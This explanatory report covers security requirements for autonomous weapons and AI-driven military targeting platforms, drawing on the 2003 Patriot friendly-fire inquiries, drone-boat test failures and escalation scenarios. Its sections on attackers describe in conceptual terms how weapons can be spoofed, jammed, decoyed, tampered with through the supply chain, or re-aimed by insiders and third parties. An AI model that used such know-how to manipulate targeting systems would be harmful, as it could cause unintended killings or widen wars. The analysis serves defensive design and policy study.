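# Security requirements for autonomous weapons and AI-driven military surveillance

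## Autonomous weapons, military surveillance platforms and what counts as a failure

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Some are decades old, such as naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles and munitions that circle until an enemy radar starts transmitting. Armed forces also use software that searches drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations for people and objects to attack, then sends the results to officers. Both kinds of system depend on sensors, stored orders, radio links and, increasingly, trained models. An enemy can interfere with each of these, and a compromised system can kill the wrong people or help widen a war, so these systems need protection beyond ordinary military computer security.

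A weapon's function determines whether it is autonomous. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026), an account of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, does not count a drone as autonomous if its pilot makes every targeting decision, but it does count some weapons that contain no AI.

No definition of autonomous weapons has worldwide agreement. The most commonly borrowed definitions come from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language article relaying The Washington Post, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use.

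### Three classes of weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still automate tasks such as finding and tracking potential targets, timing the shot and steering the final approach. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*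 (2026). Such a drone is semi-autonomous if a person chose the target first.

These categories are harder to apply to real weapons. The crew of a fire-and-forget anti-ship missile picks a ship, launches and has no further control. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker switches on and homes in on what it finds. The Department of Defense classes this missile as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on something outside the missile. If an enemy corrupts the missile's navigation, the seeker switches on over a different patch of sea and may home in on a ship that nobody chose, even though the missile's hardware and classification are unchanged.

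A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, is a radar-directed cannon that fires on missiles in the last couple of kilometres of their approach. In automatic mode, it detects and fires on them by itself while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. It is the standard example of an operator-supervised weapon, but the supervision is limited by how little time the sailor has. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 2 kilometres in under seven seconds, and in that time the sailor has to notice a mistake, decide that it is real and act.

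Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, fall into every class. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several. The Israeli Harpy, which could detect and attack radar emitters from the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, which puts those versions on the semi-autonomous side. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed it with an operator supervising. However, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target.

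Two other cases are less clear. Some analysts think that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunted retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Claims that Russia's V2U drone selects and attacks targets by itself come from Ukrainian intelligence, which is not a neutral source. Outsiders can seldom tell from wreckage whether a person or a machine chose the target.

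The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do but semi-autonomous ones by what their users *intend*. As Just Security observes, some weapons therefore count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, although they could carry out the whole attack themselves. This matters for security because, if a mode setting is all that keeps a person in the decision, anyone who can change the setting can change the weapon's class.

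An operator must also describe a target group narrowly enough. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may search for them one by one, and it is far from clear that the commander's original judgment still covers each tank.

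A hypothetical munition, used again in later examples, avoids this ambiguity. It searches a 10 km by 10 km box for mobile radars for 40 minutes and dives on one if it finds one. It is autonomous because "mobile radars" is a class of target rather than a specific group. At launch, its operator approves three things: the edges of the box, the time limit and a description of what a hostile radar looks and sounds like. The operator could not approve a list of specific objects, because a truck at 40 km/h can cross the box in 15 minutes. If the munition also has a radio link through which the operator can call off an attack, it is operator-supervised in practice, but only until an enemy jams the link.

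### Surveillance platforms and the targeting cycle

A surveillance and targeting platform is software that combines sensor and intelligence data to find and track people and objects or nominate them as targets, but does not itself fire. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so on its face it does not cover this software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues instead that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Whatever the legal answer, the argument has force for security, because an error in the software reaches the target through whichever weapon is used next.

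The second invented example is a platform of this sort, which combines drone video, intercepted communications and phone location data to produce a ranked list of target nominations for human analysts. Real systems work at a scale that makes such lists hard to check. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. According to RTVI's summary of the Post's reporting, American forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly a thousand targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half.

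American forces commonly split an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the target is a mobile radar, a person or machine first detects it, perhaps as a burst of radio energy or a shape in a video frame (find). A person or machine then identifies and locates it (fix) and follows it as it moves (track). People then decide whether to attack and with what (target). The law of war matters most at this step, because the attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. The attack follows (engage), and then an assessment of what it hit and whether to strike again (assess).

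| Step | Fusion platform | Homing missile | Ship's close-in gun | Radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches all its feeds | Crew or other sensors do this | Own radar | Own sensors, inside the box |
| Fix | Estimates identity and position | Crew or other sensors do this | Own radar and stored rules | Matches signals to a stored description |
| Track | Follows across feeds | Seeker, late in flight | Own radar | Own sensors |
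| Target | Nominates; people decide | Crew decides before launch | Gun decides; a sailor can stop it | Munition decides |
| Engage | No part | Homes in and strikes | Fires | Dives |
| Assess | Reviews later imagery and intercepts | No part | Radar shows whether the threat is still coming | No part; it has destroyed itself |

An error at one step in this table carries into the later ones. If the platform gives the wrong village as a radar's location, the strike will hit that village even if every later step goes perfectly. The last step is a weaker check than it looks, because the assessment often draws on the same feeds that produced the nomination. An enemy deception that distorted the nomination can then also distort the assessment.

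### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as designed. The possible causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes and ordinary malfunctions, as well as enemy cyber-attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain. The list also includes jamming, which drowns out a signal so that a receiver cannot use it; spoofing, which feeds a receiver a false signal that it accepts as true; and decoys.

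A munition that follows a false navigation signal off course has failed in the same sense as one with a cracked circuit board. A programme manager who promises to minimise failures is therefore promising to minimise those caused by enemies too, and cannot later excuse one by saying that the weapon worked until it was attacked.

The definition includes perceived failures, so a working weapon counts as having failed if its operators believe it has. This makes sense because an enemy who fakes a fault report can take a battery out of action without touching it.

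Under this definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never firing. A security measure that leaves the radar hunter circling uselessly for its 40 minutes is therefore a cause of failure, and designers have to weigh it as one.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Not every failure is an unintended engagement. A munition that breaks down and drops into an empty field has failed but has engaged nothing. An unintended engagement can also happen without a malfunction. If a civilian weather radar inside the search area transmits a signal close enough to the stored target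 description, the munition can destroy it while every component works to specification.

The definition depends on intent, which leaves a gap for surveillance platforms. Suppose an enemy plants false data, the platform flags a family home as a command post, and a commander orders the strike. The commander intended to hit that building but not a family. A literal reader could conclude that the engagement was intended, which would exclude one of the worst things a corrupted platform can cause from the term meant to cover it. The sensible reading is that a commander's intent covers what he believes the target to be, but the directive does not state this explicitly.

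### Reliability, safety and security

The directive's list combines three problems that engineers usually handle with different tools. Reliability concerns unintended faults, such as worn parts, cracked solder and flipped memory bits. The White House defines it as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Engineers can measure how often random faults occur and reduce the risk of failure by adding spares. If one navigation receiver fails on one mission in a thousand, and a second fails independently at the same rate, both fail on one mission in a million.

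In security, an opponent chooses the fault. The second receiver in that example may add almost no protection against spoofing, because if both receivers accept the same false signal, they fail together whenever the enemy transmits it. The figure of one in a million does not predict how often that happens. Likewise, a thousand clean trials are strong evidence about a thousand similar missions, but much weaker evidence about an enemy who is looking for a condition that nobody tested.

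Safety concerns hazards, the ways a system can harm people or property it should not, whether or not anything has broken. The weather radar case is a safety problem even though the equipment is perfectly reliable. A system can also be very safe without being useful, like a munition that is never taken out of its crate.

These aims can conflict. A natural safety rule for the radar hunter is to abandon the attack whenever it loses contact with its operator, but a cheap jammer can then defeat it every time. Removing the rule lets the munition complete its mission despite jamming, but takes away the last chance to stop a mistake. Similarly, strong checks on who may send an abort order keep impostors out, but they can also delay a genuine abort by a few critical seconds. These conflicts have no general answer because the right choice depends on what is inside the box.

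### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered orders, data or software without authority. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it. The White House bases its definition of AI security on these three properties. The definition applies from design through deployment, and covers everything from chips and data-labelling systems to the finished application.

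Integrity usually matters most in a weapon, as three possible attacks on the radar hunter illustrate. An enemy who reads its stored description of hostile radars learns what to switch off and what to imitate. This is a serious loss, but the harm comes later, and the owner can sometimes change the description in time. An enemy who disables the weapon saves one radar. An enemy who moves its search box 15 kilometres east has a working, armed munition searching ground that its owner never approved. The first two attacks deprive the owner of an advantage, but the third can directly cause an unintended engagement and may give no sign of trouble until impact.

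A breach of integrity also undermines what the White House calls controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. If an operator's screen still shows the old box after the breach, the operator will not know that anything needs correcting.

There are exceptions to the usual priority. For the ship's gun, availability arguably comes first, because a ten-second outage at the wrong moment can lead to the loss of the ship. For the fusion platform, confidentiality may come first, because the platform holds intercepts and location histories. A thief who copies them may learn who the informants are or where friendly units sleep, and people can die as a result even if the thief alters no records.

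### Attackers, sorted by access

An attacker's options depend mostly on what he can reach. An outsider with no password and no access to the hardware can still manipulate what the sensors observe. He can jam or spoof the radar hunter, or set out decoys for it. He can mislead the fusion platform by staging a scene for the drone camera or giving his phone to somebody else. Ordinary network defences do not stop these attacks, because the false information arrives as data through the system's normal inputs.

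An attacker in the supply chain tampers with chips, software updates, labelled images or ready-made models before the military receives them. Gaining access is slow and uncertain, but one success can reach every unit that shares the part. A White House order also requires national security agencies to ensure that neither a company nor an adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The order came some months after a public dispute in February between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Even a supplier acting in good faith poses a risk if it can switch off a weapon remotely, because anyone who wants to do the same has a reason to target the company.

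An attacker may also have a captured unit. Munitions crash, miss or fail to explode, and the enemy collects them. He can study them in a laboratory for as long as he likes without triggering an alarm that would alert the owner. If every munition of the type carries the same secret keys and model, he can learn about all of them by examining one.

An attacker inside the organisation may be an analyst who can edit the platform's watch list, a technician who loads mission files, or a contractor who maintains the servers. All of them have legitimate access. An outsider who has stolen the analyst's password can use the same access, since the system cannot easily tell the two apart. Such attackers may not need to break anything, because an action like shifting the corner of a search box is part of somebody's ordinary job.

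Attackers can also share what they learn from the systems they reach. Someone who has taken apart a captured radar-hunting weapon can tell a field unit that has no access to any network which decoys the next one will attack.

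## How failures lead to deaths and lost missions

A decoy, a jammer or a cracked solder joint causes harm only if it puts the system into a wrong state, such as a false label on a radar track, and the system or its crew then fires because of it. People can intervene at every step. Engineers can remove the fault, a cross-check can expose the wrong state, and a crew can hold fire or abort a missile in flight. If all of that fails, the harm is still limited if the warhead is small or the missile comes down in an empty stretch of sea.

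The same wrong state can also keep a weapon from firing when it should. If a ship's close-in gun labels an incoming missile as a friendly aircraft, the gun does not fire, and the missile can kill sailors.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Official inquiries into both accidents traced the whole chain from failure to death in unusual detail. A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks aircraft and missiles, a computer that classifies each track, and launchers that fire interceptors. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

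### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol coming straight at them, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry. The battery sent the jet an identification query and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The missile killed both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

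The identification query is part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers a radio signal with a code. The table lists the Board's findings at each link. The last column gives the Board's recommendations, those of the commander who reviewed them, and remedies that follow from the findings.

| Link | What went wrong | What could have broken the chain |
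|---|---|---|
| Fault | The jet's transponder failed, probably through a loss of power, without a cockpit warning | A warning for every type of failure, or an IFF check after take-off |
| Wrong state | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and a descending jet fitted them | Narrower criteria, based on the threat from Iraq |
| Wrong state | The battery lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used | Direct links to headquarters; the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
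| Engagement | Training had taught the crew to fire early and trust the system | Practice with false alarms, or a slightly longer wait |
| Harm | The return route took no account of the Patriots' positions | A route outside the missiles' reach |

The Board judged that only two of these breaks would likely have saved the jet on their own. An encrypted transponder reply would have prevented the shot. A delay would probably have prevented it too, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its path changed. The other breaks would have improved the jet's chances of survival.

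### The Hornet

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had led a study of both accidents, describes what happened next.

On 2 April, a Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, and investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

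According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official summary instead blamed two Patriot batteries for misidentifying the jet as an Iraqi missile and said that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but did not explain why. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) treats the stray seeker as only a possible explanation. Better classification criteria would help prevent similar shootdowns if the computer mistook the jet for a missile, but not if it was tracking a missile that did not exist and the jet happened to be nearby.

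According to Hawley, the new safeguard, standby mode, gave commanders their second look but also created a hazard, because an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, with some justification, since the crews were doing what the Army had trained them to do.

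### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

The Board found three main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share a reliable picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery operating almost alone. Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly.

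The last problem arises partly because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, a system that wrongly fires on one friendly sortie in 4,000 shoots at about as many friends as enemies. Patriot's error rate was far lower, with two friendly aircraft shot down in about 41,000 sorties. Even so, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculates that those two shoot-downs made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units.

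Much of this was foreseeable. According to Hawley, operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the information did not reach operators' training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that crews had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

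The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving the shared picture, giving operators more control and creating safe return corridors for aircraft. The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught operators to question the computer's labels, but in 2017 Hawley still considered the training too short for such a complex job.

Immediately after a Patriot unit shot down the Hornet in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This removed the main route to another friendly-fire death, but it also left Patriot largely unable to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can obtain permission. The restriction did no harm because no more missiles came, but it could have led to the loss of a base if the enemy had had any left.

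### Failures that cost the mission

A weapon can fail without firing at anyone, as many drones in Ukraine do when jamming cuts their links. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report published in Dawn, describes two failures involving the Navy's drone boats. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the water.

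Reuters' source blamed both software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them. This account is much weaker evidence than the Patriot inquiries, because it comes from one anonymous person, and the Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

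An account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* says that the engines were in neutral for towing and that the plan was to leave the autonomy software off until the boats were well out to sea. If those precautions are only software settings, the tow crew relies on the same kind of component that the test is meant to check. A physical engine cut-off would be an independent barrier.

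In another Navy exercise, personnel worked through the night to tow ashore drone boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. No 2026 failure of an autonomous weapon appears to have a public inquiry comparable to the Tornado's.

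### One flaw in a thousand weapons

The boats failed a few at a time. A common-cause failure, in which many units fail at once because they share a flaw, can be far worse even when the average error rate is the same.

Suppose a force launches 1,000 munitions, each with a 0.001 probability of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. There is a 37% chance of no errors, and ten or more are extremely unlikely. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same software, and there is a 0.001 probability that the day's conditions trigger a flaw that makes every munition attack the wrong target. The expected number of errors is still one, but there will be either none or 1,000.

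| Source of the risk | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 1 | 37% | About 1 in 9 million |
| One shared flaw | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nine-tenths independent, one-tenth shared | About 1 | 41% | About 1 in 10,000 |

The third row is closest to real equipment, which has both kinds of fault. Even when only a tenth of the risk is shared, that tenth accounts for practically all of the chance of a mass failure.

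All the onboard computer systems on eight F-22 fighters shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment, according to a retired general whom Scharre cites. Spare computers running the same software would not have helped.

As with the two spoofed navigation receivers, the calculated odds no longer apply once an enemy finds what triggers the failure, because the enemy can wait until all 1,000 munitions are in the air before triggering it.

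Dividing the force between two independently written versions of the software reduces the risk of losing control of every munition at once. If each version has a 0.001 probability of a fatal flaw, the expected number of errors remains one, but the chance of losing control of all 1,000 munitions drops from one in a thousand to one in a million. However, the chance of at least one mass failure, now of 500 munitions, roughly doubles, and there are two sets of software to maintain and protect.

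### Scharre's argument about damage before correction

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, builds his case against relying on autonomous weapons around what he calls damage potential, the harm that a malfunctioning weapon can do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on what the weapon carries, how far it reaches, how fast it attacks and how long correction takes. A military must add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them.

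His comparison puts the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars, in four different weapons. The HARM, an American missile that a crew fires at a particular radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only something in its narrow field of view. The Harpy can search a wide area for over two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A hypothetical reusable drone that needs approval for each shot can search just as widely, but its controller can stop after the first mistake. If the drone needs no approval, it can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

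Scharre claims that people limit how many errors follow the first one, not that they prevent the first. People also tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time.

The Patriot accidents both support and weaken this argument. Commanders intervened between the two shoot-downs, which were 11 days apart, and after the second they stopped Patriot from firing freely. But Patriot crews had the same training, watched displays driven by the same software and had learned to trust it. People in that position are much less independent than Scharre assumes. Approval limits the damage only if the approver learns what the last shot hit and has time to stop the next one.

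### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Such accidents are likely when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure causes another before people can respond. His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Scharre recounts that several minor faults combined within 13 seconds. Operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.

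Scharre applies the theory to Patriot, where a transponder fault, broad computer criteria and a trusting crew had separate causes but together killed two men. He adds that the danger is greater in war because an enemy looks for such combinations.

High-reliability theory, by contrast, holds that good organisations can keep accidents very rare, even though complexity makes them possible. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied aircraft carriers and other hazardous operations that had surprisingly few serious accidents. They credited the organisations' constant training, their backups and their practice of letting the person with the most relevant knowledge make urgent decisions, regardless of rank.

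The Patriot record fits this second theory better than Scharre's account suggests. Exercises had exposed the poor IFF performance, tests had exposed the misclassifications, and Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. Acting on this evidence might well have saved both aircraft, so Patriot is a weak example of an unavoidable accident.

High reliability is nevertheless hard to achieve with autonomous weapons. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft every day, so they see the results of small mistakes and can correct them. But Patriot crews rarely fire in combat, and a new type of munition may never have faced a real enemy before the first day of a war. The enemy then changes its methods, making some of the crews' experience obsolete. Perrow's pessimism seems more justified for a weapon widely used against a capable enemy than for a ship's gun that its crew tests constantly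 and switches on only when needed.

### Compared with people

Defenders of autonomy reply that people make terrible mistakes too, often while frightened, exhausted or under fire. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. People also err outside combat. Rhem (2001), in *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*, reports that a Navy pilot on a range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three 500-pound bombs, killing six people. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* calls for evidence-based debates about military AI that also consider how autonomy might improve the conduct of war. This is a fair demand, because a machine that errs half as often as the people it replaces could save many lives.

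Testing whether it does so is difficult because people and machines would have to judge the same scenes, with the same mix of friends, enemies and civilians and the same attempts at deception. Researchers would need to count wrong attacks and missed targets separately, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks but misses every target. They would also have to agree on the denominator for the error rate. For example, Patriot's two shoot-downs amount to 18% of American engagements but about 0.005% of coalition sorties.

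Small samples also make error rates hard to establish. If the 11 Patriot engagements are treated as a random sample, the two errors are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 engagements without an error. Simulations can provide that many engagements, but only under conditions their designers thought to include.

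No military appears to have published a comparison of this kind for autonomous weapons, and companies' statements do not provide one. Anduril told Reuters that the documented failures were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, which gives a rough number of tests but not the number of failures.

Even a good comparison of average error rates would leave out flaws that machines share. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements, human crews err independently in two on average, while the machines either all err together, with probability 0.001, or not at all. The machines make half as many errors on average, but only they have a realistic chance of making 1,000 errors at once. A commander who cares only about the average should choose the machines, but one who fears that 1,000 wrong attacks in an hour could lose or widen a war may reasonably choose the people. To inform that choice, researchers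 would have to measure how often two units err on the same scene, as well as how often each errs alone.

A commander can limit the worst case without knowing any of these rates. If no more than 50 single-use munitions with the same software are in the air at once, a shared flaw can cause at most 50 wrong attacks before someone has a chance to stop the next launch.

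## How failures can escalate a conflict

A cap on the number of munitions in the air limits how many mistaken attacks one flaw can cause, but not how another government responds to them. One missile that hits the wrong warship may lead to an apology or to a war, depending on what the other side's leaders believe about the attack, how long they have to think, and whether anyone has died.

In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or widen a war are still lacking. The table sets out four, each as a sequence of claims that must all be true for the scenario to hold.

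| Route | What sets it off | Why nobody corrects it | How the conflict widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outpace leaders | Both sides let weapons fire without approval, and one side's shot triggers the other's | The exchange grows before leaders can learn of it and order a halt | Leaders treat the losses as a reason to fight |
| A malfunction looks like an order | A weapon attacks something its owner never meant to attack | The victim sees the attack but not its cause | The victim retaliates for a decision that nobody made |
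| A third party provokes an incident | An outsider makes somebody else's weapon attack the wrong target | Nobody finds the tampering, or nobody believes the evidence | The victim punishes the weapon's owner |
| Blinded sensors look like preparation for an attack | A fault or an intruder disrupts a state's surveillance or early warning | The state cannot rule out that an attack is about to follow | It strikes, or puts its forces on alert, while it still can |

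### Where the chains are weak

Suppose two uncrewed patrol boats from rival navies have orders to return fire, each takes two seconds to do so, and a stray shot starts an exchange. If the navies need ten minutes to learn of it and send a stop order, the boats have time to fire 300 shots between them. But if each boat carries eight missiles, they run out after about half a minute, and both boats are wrecked. The fighting spreads only if other armed units nearby have orders to join in or the leaders choose to avenge the boats.

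Writers on autonomy call this danger a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but nobody has the authority to impose such a pause on two navies.

The victim of a malfunction has to judge whether somebody ordered the attack. A denial helps only a little, because a guilty government would also deny it. Suppose that of 100 cross-border drone strikes, governments ordered 90 and the other ten were malfunctions. If governments deny all ten malfunctions and half of the strikes they ordered, victims hear 55 denials, of which ten are true. A denial therefore raises the probability of an accident from 10% to just 18%. To be more convincing, the owner must offer something that a guilty government would be reluctant to give, such as grounding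 every weapon of the same type or handing over the drone's logs. The logs may reveal how the weapon works, so even an innocent owner has a reason to withhold them.

An adversary can benefit from making another country's autonomous weapon fail, even without starting a war. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made this point in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, a week after the White House ordered the rewrite of Directive 3000.09 (Gallego, 2026). He argued that if an American autonomous weapon harms allied troops or civilians, the host country may restrict or revoke US access, bases or overflight rights. That gives adversaries a reason to trigger such incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". Gallego asked whether the Department of Defense had assessed this threat and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He requested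 answers within two weeks.

The letter is a warning about the incentive for such an attack and contains no example of one. The incentive is plausible. An enemy who wants an air base closed might achieve more, at much less risk, by making one of the base's drones kill villagers outside the fence than by firing missiles at the runway. Even proof of the tampering may not keep the base open, because it would show the host government that foreigners can turn the weapons on its citizens.

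Interference with a government's sensors alarms it because an attacker would want to blind it before striking. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) argues that a conventional war could cause this alarm by accident. Some satellites that warn of nuclear missiles also support conventional operations, so an enemy may attack them for conventional reasons and the victim may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Intrusions into computer networks are similarly ambiguous. Copying intercepts from the fusion platform takes much the same access as shutting it down, so an analyst who finds an intruder cannot easily tell spying from sabotage. These misreadings lead to escalation only if the state also fears losing its forces by waiting, and a government with missile submarines safely at sea has much less reason to hurry.

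### Three real incidents

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to advise his superiors. Relations between the two countries were very poor because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

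Nobody had interfered with the satellites, so the case is evidence for only part of the sensor route. It shows that a warning system can produce a convincing false alarm during a tense month, and that escalation can stop when a person compares the warning with other evidence. How close the world came to war is less certain, because much of the story rests on Petrov's own later interviews and a launch would have required decisions by people well above his rank.

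Petrov's best argument, that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, would have failed against a deliberate deception. The system reported an implausibly low number because it was malfunctioning. An enemy able to insert false launches to deceive the Soviet Union would have chosen a more believable number.

A malfunction between nuclear powers also ended without escalation. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan near the town of Mian Channu. India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but it did not retaliate. The single missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis at the time. If it had hit a full airliner during a border war, Pakistan would have found it much harder to accept that the launch was an accident.

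The third incident supports the view that uncrewed systems make restraint easier. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". He was also willing to interpret a hostile act as an error, suggesting that somebody "loose and stupid" might have shot down the drone. Iran said it had spared an American patrol aircraft flying nearby with 35 people aboard.

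Events six months later suggest that the absence of a crew mattered. In December 2019 a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and within a week the United States had bombed an Iran-backed militia and killed Iran's most prominent general, Qassem Soleimani. But other things had happened by then, including an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

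Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, tested the idea more carefully in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national security professionals two versions of the same crisis, in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone tended to respond with more restraint. He then checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases.

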